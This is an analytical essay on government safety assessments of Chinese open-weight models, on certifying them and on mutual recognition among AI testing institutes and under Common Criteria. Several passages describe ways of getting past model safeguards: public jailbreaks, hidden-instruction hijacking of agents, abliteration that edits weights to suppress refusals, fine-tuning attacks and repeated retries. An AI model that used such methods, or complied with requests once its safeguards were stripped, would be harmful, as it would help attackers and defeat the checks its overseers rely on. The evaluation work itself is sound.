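CAISI had been assessing Chinese models for almost a year before K3. Its first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. The best-known result, reported in NIST (2025), was that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

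In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models. It also found that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English. Other trained behaviour, including refusals, may also vary with the language of the request, so a certificate for refusals should state which languages the certifier tested.

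The next report covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and judged to be about eight months behind the leading American models. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

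p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

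The table shows how these reports and the two from July 2026 dealt with safeguards.

| Model | Report | Main result on ability | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models | Malicious requests, with a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, behind American leaders | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | None reported |
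| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Requests, public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Best open-weight model at hacking, far behind American leaders | Whether it refused the hacking tasks |

None of these safeguard results comes from a model that the testers had fine-tuned.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to what a certificate would cover. Z.ai released the model with open weights on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it did not depend on Z.ai's service or cooperation.

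The testers began with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model, but GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when the testers gave it work to do instead of a question. It worked through up to 300 turns of exploit development on ten ExploitBench tasks, which gave no malicious purpose. Security staff also write exploits, to check whether a flaw is serious, so there is some reason for a model to help. But an attacker can leave out the criminal purpose. A certificate based on the 30 requests alone would have made GLM-5.2's safeguards look much better than they are.

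In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so the result does not show how much they would help an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent acts against its user. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. This protection is useful even in an open-weight model, because a company that runs the model for its own staff has no reason to remove it.

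CAISI did not test any version of the model with its built-in safeguards removed. It warned that people can remove refusals by methods such as abliteration, which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. It therefore called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In its shorter summary, CAISI (2026) wrote that an open-weight model's safeguards, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted".

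The warning is fair, but it leaves out how much time and money it takes to remove the safeguards. A buyer would want to know whether removal takes ten minutes or a month, and CAISI had the weights, servers and engineers to find out. Attackers may not need to spend the few thousand dollars that the House committees estimated for Z.ai's newest open model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders can repeat such tests on the public weights.

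GLM-5.3 also shows that testing one model file establishes little about what the model will do after further training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to additional training. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training budget, but a rival company or a government might.

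### How far open-weight models trail

Shortly before the K3 report, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

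Barry reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, this time with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The eight-month lag CAISI found for V4 Pro is a broader measure, covering mathematics, science and software as well as hacking.

UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The limit of 100 million tokens per attempt could also cause a model that needs long reasoning to be underestimated. UK AISI planned to test K3 in the same way once the weights were released, but it does not appear to have published the results by early December.

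Safeguards did little to hinder DeepSeek V4 Pro. It sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. Attackers could afford to do the same, since a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised price, against about $85 for Opus 4.5. If a model refused four times out of five, and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would get past the refusals about 89% of the time, for around $12. A certificate that reported only the refusal rate for a single attempt would not show the effect of retrying.

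### Objections to CAISI's methods

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends partly on tests that outsiders cannot see. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro scored 46% on the non-public part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only reasoning test among the nine, so it may account for as much as a fifth of the estimate.

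Private tests make sense because public questions and answers get into training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on CAISI's public hacking benchmark too, by an estimated 32% to 46%. But DeepSeek cannot check the PortBench result or learn from it. A certifier that used private tests could let a second laboratory run them in confidence.

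The choice of comparison models also affects the results. In its safeguard tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without any added filters to American models with their developers' filters on. This comparison reflects what users encounter, but it does not show whether Z.ai trains refusals less well than American companies do. To test that, CAISI would have to compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

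To compare costs, CAISI looked for American models that were about as good as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. A tester that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would probably not have published this result, or the finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking well.

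CAISI nevertheless has an openly stated national interest. Its mission includes evaluating "adversary" systems, representing US interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISI does not appear to have directly answered the objection that this interest could bias its evaluations. Its best defence is that it describes its methods in detail and reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up correctly.

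Private testers sometimes disagree with CAISI's rankings. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws, including one at a major American bank. That test is also private. It used different kinds of flaw from CAISI's, so both results could be right.

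Ordinary mistakes may distort results more than national bias does. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and at first got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explains that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores its work in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mainly to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the average rose to 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8.

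If the Japanese testers had stopped at the first result, they would have reported that one of the most capable open-weight models for hacking was almost harmless. They noticed that the result was misleading because they could compare it with an older model from the same company. A certifier testing a new developer's first model would have no earlier model to compare it with.

### Agreement between allies and between rivals

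The joint K3 assessment is more credible than one by a single institute, mostly because two teams are more likely to catch a technical error. The second institute's involvement does less to show that the assessment is neutral. Britain and the United States are close allies, and readers in Beijing may suspect that both governments want Chinese models to look dangerous or second-rate. If the two institutes do share that bias, having both involved adds little credibility.

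British and American interests are not identical. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI. The two institutes work together in the international network of AI testing institutes, so they have practice in agreeing on methods. That practice helps with a joint test but makes their results less independent.

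Agreement between CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory would be much stronger evidence, because national interest could not easily explain it. One candidate is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the academy launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and tests Chinese models with help from industry. The academy and CAISI are not known to have published results from a common test.

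Open weights would make such a comparison easy. Each laboratory could download the same file, check its hash, and attack it with the same public tools and the same number of training steps. The laboratories would have to agree on the test and publish their results at the same time, so that neither could adjust its figures to match the other's. They would not need a treaty, a shared building or the developer's permission.

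The ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 are a small example of agreement between Chinese and foreign testers. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points, Japan's institute 8.34 and CAISI about 9.8, although CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. But Z.ai and CAISI both gain from a high score, because Z.ai wants to advertise a capable model and CAISI has reason to stress a foreign danger. A shared finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak would be more convincing, because Z.ai would have nothing to gain from it.

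### Using the reports as evidence

These reports can already influence decisions. A company that runs GLM-5.2 now has public warning that the model will help write exploits, so it would be harder for the company to claim in a Manila court that nobody could have foreseen such misuse. The European Commission could treat the K3 results as a reason to examine the model. Businesses can use the estimated gap between open and closed models to decide how quickly to fix their systems. Moonshot may have had such findings in mind when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, though nothing public confirms this.

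The reports would need several changes to become certificates, most importantly a pass mark. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", which is a fair summary but not one a buyer or customs officer can act on. CAISI would also have to identify the exact files it tested. It tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users, but CAISI published no hashes for it.

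A developer normally applies for a certificate. A tester can evaluate open weights without an application, but it then lacks the training records and cannot ask the developer to fix a weakness before release. Applicants also accept conditions, such as reporting new attacks or submitting the next version, but Moonshot and Z.ai have accepted none.

The reports have no legal effect of their own. In the United States, they are most likely to gain legal effect through federal purchasing, because NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate AI at the procurement stage for a government platform. A purchasing officer could then reject a model because of CAISI's results, even if the developer never knew CAISI was testing it.

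That would make a right of appeal important. The international standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, requires them to have a process for complaints and appeals. Neither institute's reports mention such a process for Chinese developers. Moonshot can publish its own figures or write to the institutes, but it cannot compel a second test. The institutes updated the K3 assessment on 12 August without noting on the page what they had changed. A certifier would have to explain such a change, because anyone who had relied on the first version would need to know whether the verdict was still valid.

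## The international network of AI safety institutes and mutual recognition

UK AISI and CAISI, which assessed Kimi K3 together, both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network is the most obvious place for governments to agree to accept each other's tests of open-weight models, but its members have not announced any such agreement.

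### From Seoul to a new name

The Network grew out of a statement that a group of governments signed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the signatories set no specific goals and listed only what their cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations. Germany and Italy signed but did not become separate members, and Kenya joined later.

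The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, chose four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of other countries. The statement qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The work on testing "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of domestic test results. A member could therefore keep all its results to itself without breaking a promise, and the statement does not mention recognising another member's results.

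The members also differ in power and size. CSIS found in 2024 that only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role. Most members had budgets of around $10 million a year, while the British institute had about $65 million. Those figures are old, but the inequality matters for recognition because small institutes have the most to gain from relying on a larger one's tests and are the least able to check them.

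In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI. The Network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego that December, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST wrote in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

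The Network never had the power to recognise certificates, so it did not lose that power when it was renamed. A focus on measurement may even help mutual recognition, since laboratories cannot rely on each other's results until they measure the same thing. As far as is known, the members last met in Seoul in July 2026, when they also completed their first guidance document (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

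### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint tests.

| Published | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
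| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | Work by AI agents in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, hacking | Two open models, unnamed | 119 hacking exercises | United Kingdom, EU, Australia |

The participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. The three named models all came from companies in member countries (Meta, Google and France's Mistral), so the Network has not publicly tested a Chinese model by name. None of the exercises measured whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

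The first exercise is the best evidence on whether one institute's result could replace another's, because three teams gave the same model the same public questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9% correct answers, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The model therefore made almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the American one.

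The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to two causes. They had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap of about two standard errors, which chance could just about explain.

The differences were larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model's score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent more time improving theirs. If a rule had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two without any laboratory making an error.

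More effort raised the American score and made the model look better, but in a test of tamper resistance it makes the model look worse, because a skilled attacker finds more weaknesses. Suppose each configuration of a fine-tuning attack has an independent 5% chance of breaking Model H's safeguards. A laboratory that tries ten configurations has a 40% chance of breaking them at least once, and one that tries forty has an 87% chance. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model against fine-tuning. A developer would prefer the first laboratory, and a government that accepted its verdict without asking how many configurations it tried would be accepting a weaker test.

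On this evidence, one institute could not safely have used another's score in place of its own when the teams first reported their results. After the teams compared code and logs, the mathematics scores were close enough for most purposes. Recognition would therefore have to cover a complete method, including the code and the records of each run.

Open weights helped because all three teams could obtain the same model. The institutes still listed the model's version, its quantization and the hardware among the factors that can change a score. Comparing hashes of the weight files would confirm that the teams had the same version and quantization.

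### Whose judgement of harm?

The second exercise tested safeguards directly. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while other members translated prompts and checked the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking. A separate AI model judged every answer, and people then reviewed its verdicts.

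On average, the reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Withholding this is reasonable in research on methods, but a buyer or regulator cannot act on a score without knowing which model received it.

The judge model was much too lenient in some languages. Japanese reviewers rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of harmful requests, while the judge rejected only 41. For the other model, the reviewers rejected 30 and the judge 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, while one that used human reviewers would have reported 20% for the same answers.

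Human reviewers also disagreed. The model gave similar answers in English and French to a prompt about how a rogue agent in a digital war had learned to disable copyright enforcement, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in national law. The Canadian institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired at the start of 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, another member of the network. Supplying the full text would be legal in Canada but infringe copyright in Britain, and better measurement cannot change that. Mutual recognition is more plausible for tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because governments judge such help in much the same way.

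Language made a large difference to some results. In Japan's run, attacks that hid an instruction in the prompt succeeded against one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. A government that accepted an English-only test of this model would badly underestimate the risk to its Japanese speakers.

Kenya's part in the exercise illustrates how recognition might work between unequal partners. Its institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the arrangement as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and had no documented right to do so. Vij and colleagues, however, describe discussions in which all the institutes refined the definitions. Even so, if Kenya accepted a Singaporean certificate on these terms, it could not check the work.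 Singapore depended on Kenya for Kiswahili speakers to judge the answers, so Kenya could reasonably ask for the right to rerun a sample of the tests in return.

### Agents, broken tests and chance

The Network published the third exercise alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. It tested agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tested model handled between 33% and 57% of the fraud and data-leak tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks.

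Each score rested on one run of 156 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of possible ones, a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A certifier could distinguish a model that scored 57% from one that scored 35%, but it could not be confident that a model that scored 54% exceeded a 50% limit.

The Canadian testers also found that the weaker model, which had open weights, did 8 points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. They think it was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, because it often failed to operate the translated tools. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Because the model's weights are open, anyone could improve its Farsi by fine-tuning it on Farsi text, and could make it less safe without intending to.

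The British, EU and Australian teams agreed on a common set-up for the hacking tasks, and then each varied different settings. They gave the models ten attempts at every task. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made little difference. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's average score on the easier set of tasks by 39%. The report's list of key findings wrongly attributes this drop to the other model, and a foreign regulator who read only the summary would not notice the mistake.

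On about half of the tasks in the easier set, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the results depend heavily on how a laboratory counts attempts. If a model solves a task in two attempts out of ten, one laboratory may record a 20% success rate and another may record that the model can solve it. The second method is usually better for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying.

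Some failures were caused by faults in the tests, not by the models. The instructions for one task said to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A government that received only the final score would mistake these failures for evidence of lower capability, much as happened in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3. Institutes would have to exchange transcripts, at least for a sample of tasks, before accepting each other's low scores as reassuring.

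### Agreed practice and open questions

After the San Diego meeting, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the members agreed. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they design a test;
- report their methods and reasons so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
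- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them;
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The second and third points would help recognition most. A tamper-resistance test has to estimate the attacker's best performance, so a laboratory that used a weak attack would depart from agreed practice. But the members did not say how much effort is enough, and their scores on the reading test diverged on this point.

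They did not settle whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm. They also did not decide which measures to put first when money is short, how much to publish about methods that could help attackers, or how to test complete AI systems as well as models. They disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. This matters because a government can compare two reports on Model H only if both have to state the attack budget.

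The guidance the Network completed in July 2026 covers automated evaluations, which score a model's answers without direct human judgement. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that another language model often does the scoring, so evaluators need to handle problems like the lenient judge in the Japanese test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant for third-party evaluators, who could become certifiers if a law gave their findings legal effect.

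Guidance on how to measure a model does not determine when a developer may release it openly. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that there was no common standard for that decision, and that one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The Network's published work has not set such a standard.

### Four proposals

The most direct proposal for recognition, *Safer together*, appeared on the OECD's AI policy website before the San Francisco meeting. It draws on a report by the think tank The Future Society and says that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility "across the entire network", which would spare developers repeated tests and save institutes money. It does not propose that governments give these results legal effect.

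It recommends a secretariat, which recognition would need to keep a list of accepted tests and handle disputes. The secretariat could rotate among the members, stay in one country, or sit within an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. A rotating office might lose track of old decisions, while a permanent one in Washington or London would struggle to convince a Chinese developer that it was neutral. An international organisation would look more neutral but probably act more slowly.

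CSIS would begin with shared definitions and methods. It compares them to a ruler on which each government can choose its own limit, as governments do for cars and aircraft. This corresponds to accepting foreign test reports, which is the shallowest form of recognition and the easiest to reach because governments do not have to agree on how much risk to accept. CSIS also points to the US government's star ratings for car safety, which let buyers compare cars. A rating for open-weight models could work similarly, with one star for safeguards that survive 100 steps of fine-tuning and more stars for those that survive 1,000 or 10,000. Microsoft helped fund the CSIS paper, and large developers would benefit from fewer duplicate tests, but so would small developers, which have less money for compliance.

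*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes three tiers of membership. Core members would have established institutes, full votes and access to everything the Network shares, and would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and receive selected material but have no vote. Observers, such as companies and universities, would join particular projects. The paper does not link these tiers to the recognition of test results. One way to do so would be to accept results only from core members, but this would give the largest institutes control over a market in which their own countries' companies compete.

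*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes decide what to share based on the harm a leak could do. They would share testing standards and software by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and the results of tests on released models. They would normally withhold unreleased models and the results of tests on them, though they might share these with particular allies.

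### What a shared fine-tuning test would need

A common test is the easiest part of mutual recognition, because the weights are public after release, researchers have published attack tools, and the institutes have practised running the same code. The institutes would still have to choose the attacks, the budget and the permitted loss of capability.

The institutes could also divide the testing, which is how recognition would save the most money. A test like the one by Hossain and colleagues needs 360 runs per model, so three institutes could do 120 each. To check each other's work, each could repeat 12 randomly chosen runs from another's share. If a fifth of an institute's runs were faulty, those 12 would include at least one faulty run about 93% of the time. Thurnherr warns that avoiding all duplication could lead to a "research monoculture". Repeating some runs with independently written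 code would reduce that danger.

A common pass mark is much less likely. Adan and colleagues consider the acceptable level of risk mainly a question of values and would leave it outside the Network. That fits the CSIS ruler, but it prevents mutual recognition of certificates unless governments agree on a risk limit elsewhere.

Confidentiality is less of a problem for fine-tuning tests than for other tests, since attackers already know the basic techniques. The sensitive part is the scoring, because testers need dangerous questions and correct answers to judge whether an altered model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive methods only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. The closest such group in the Network is the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, so Kenya or Singapore might have to accept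 a verdict without seeing how the testers reached it. To avoid this, all the institutes could attack the model with the same public code, and each could score the altered version with its own secret questions.

Timing is a harder problem. A certificate for open weights is most useful if the model is tested before its weights are published, but Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes keep these early results to themselves, because companies might otherwise stop cooperating. Adan and colleagues likewise advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Under both proposals, most members would learn the results only after the weights were released, unless the developer agreed to share the results sooner.

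Governments would also want to know whether a foreign institute does its work properly. Members of the Common Criteria system for IT security review one another's work, but the Network is not known to have a similar procedure. An inexpensive way to start would be to build on the first exercise. Every year, each institute could test the same open-weight model, send its code and logs to two others, and explain any difference in results above an agreed size. Laboratories in other industries routinely test identical samples to compare their accuracy.

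Most of the institutes lack legal authority, so an agreement among them would bind only the institutes, not the ministries and courts that decide whether a product may be sold. For example, CAISI could promise to trust a Japanese test, but the Commerce Department would be free to ignore it. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, but even it could use a British result only as evidence for its own decision, because the AI Act has no certificates for general-purpose models.

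Finally, the members would need a way to withdraw trust. Adan and colleagues described the Network in 2024 as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal rules for eligibility or decisions, and no such rules are known to have followed. *Safer together* warns that political tension could end cooperation between institutes that had come to depend on each other. A workable agreement would set out the grounds for suspending an institute and what happens to its earlier results. Open weights make those results easier to deal with, because any member can download the certified file years later, check its hash and repeat the test, whereas a company may retire a closed model.

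### The Chinese association

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from developers in China, which is not a member of the Network and did not sign the Seoul statement on which membership was based. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that China had no official national AI safety institute, and that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. The US government had raised concerns that China would misuse AI.

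The first of these obstacles has shrunk. In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. This coalition of existing bodies includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Adan and colleagues had named people or centres at all three as possible partners. The Shanghai laboratory built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and the academy runs tests on a platform called Fangsheng.

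The association can represent Chinese experts abroad, but it would be an awkward certifier because one body must be responsible for a certificate, and a coalition would have to decide which member that is. The academy has the clearest official standing because it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but this would also make foreign governments doubt its independence. They would find it hard to insist that a tester have no national interest, since CAISI is openly mandated to promote American interests.

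The association is not known to have joined a Network exercise or signed an agreement with a member institute, but there has been contact between researchers. In April 2025, people from several of the institutes and from Tsinghua University attended a conference in Singapore on research priorities for AI safety. Britain invited Chinese officials to only some sessions of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Adan and colleagues compare this arrangement with associate membership of the Network, one of the possibilities they list for China.

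### Admit a Chinese body, or start with allies?

The main reason to admit a Chinese body is that it could examine Chinese models before release. Moonshot and Alibaba are unlikely to send unpublished weights to London or Washington, but they might give them to a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai. If that laboratory used a test the Network had helped design, foreign governments would have some reason to believe the result. Chinese testers could also challenge CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai from inside the Network. Countries such as Kenya, where people may use both Chinese and American models, would get a test that both sides had helped write.

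Those who would start with trusted members can point to the Network's own record. Three friendly institutes needed weeks of meetings and shared debugging to agree on how well one model did school mathematics. They resolved the disagreement by openly discussing code and logs, and members would be more careful about what they disclose if a rival government joined. Methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could also leak, and they are useful to attackers. A group of allies could agree on a test sooner and invite others to use it.

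However, a test designed only by allies may never be applied to the models that matter most. Chinese developers would have little reason to accept a standard their own experts did not help write, and the Network cannot compel them. Adan and colleagues observe that companies cooperate with the British and American institutes partly because the companies are based in those countries and face pressure from their governments. By the same reasoning, only Chinese authorities have that kind of influence over DeepSeek.

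Much of this disagreement depends on what the members would share. A comparison that uses a public model, public attack code and a published budget gives a rival almost nothing new, so fear of leaks is a poor reason to exclude a Chinese laboratory. The case for a small group is much stronger when the work involves unreleased American models or secret questions about weapons. The temporary project groups that Adan and colleagues propose would allow both arrangements. A Chinese laboratory could join one to test the fine-tuning resistance of, say, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2, and either side could leave when the project ended.

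Such a project would not be enough to check models before release. A Chinese laboratory would also need early access to the next DeepSeek or Moonshot model and permission to send its findings abroad. The developers could grant access voluntarily, but the Chinese government would probably have a say in which findings could be shared abroad.

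## Mutual recognition of IT security certificates under Common Criteria

Governments already rely on each other's software tests under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) have accepted each other's certificates since about 2000. Unlike the Network, the arrangement has rules on who may issue a certificate, how far other members must accept it and when they may refuse. It had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

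### Who issues certificates, and who checks the issuers

About half the members have issued certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan. The others, such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh, only accept them. A country can therefore join without its own laboratory, which would suit a government like Nigeria's.

A licensed laboratory, often a commercial company, tests the product. The national certifier supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate if it agrees with the findings. A sponsor, usually the developer, pays for the work.

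Before a country can issue certificates that others must accept, experts from existing members watch its certifier at work. Under the CCRA (2004) procedure for this "shadow certification", at least two experts visit for two weeks, review at least two evaluations and write a report. Members repeat such assessments about every five years.

Two evaluations are a small sample. If one in ten of a certifier's evaluations were faulty, two chosen at random would include a faulty one only 19% of the time. The visit is better suited to checking whether the certifier's staff understand the standard and supervise their laboratories properly.

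### One product, from Dongguan to Delft

MindSpore is Huawei's open-source framework for building and running AI models. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) records that Huawei developed version 1.9 in China and sponsored its evaluation in the Netherlands. SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, tested that version. TrustCB, a company that runs the Dutch scheme in cooperation with the interior ministry, certified it in April 2024.

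The laboratory tested MindSpore against its security target, a document that sets out what a product is supposed to protect and under what conditions. The two functions it covered were generating adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and hardening image-recognition models against them. The testers repeated all of Huawei's tests and added others. They also spent six weeks attacking hardened models with adversarial samples made in other frameworks and found no weakness they could exploit.

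The evaluation excluded training models with MindSpore and running trained ones, which are the main uses of such a framework. A buyer who knew only that MindSpore was certified would probably overestimate what the laboratory had checked. Buyers of a "certified" open-weight model could make the same mistake if the certificate covered only refusals in English.

The certificate covers only version 1.9. TÜV Rheinland Nederland (2022) issued a separate certificate for version 1.2 at a lower level, and it expires in April 2027. Huawei had already released version 2.0 by the time the laboratory finished evaluating version 1.9.

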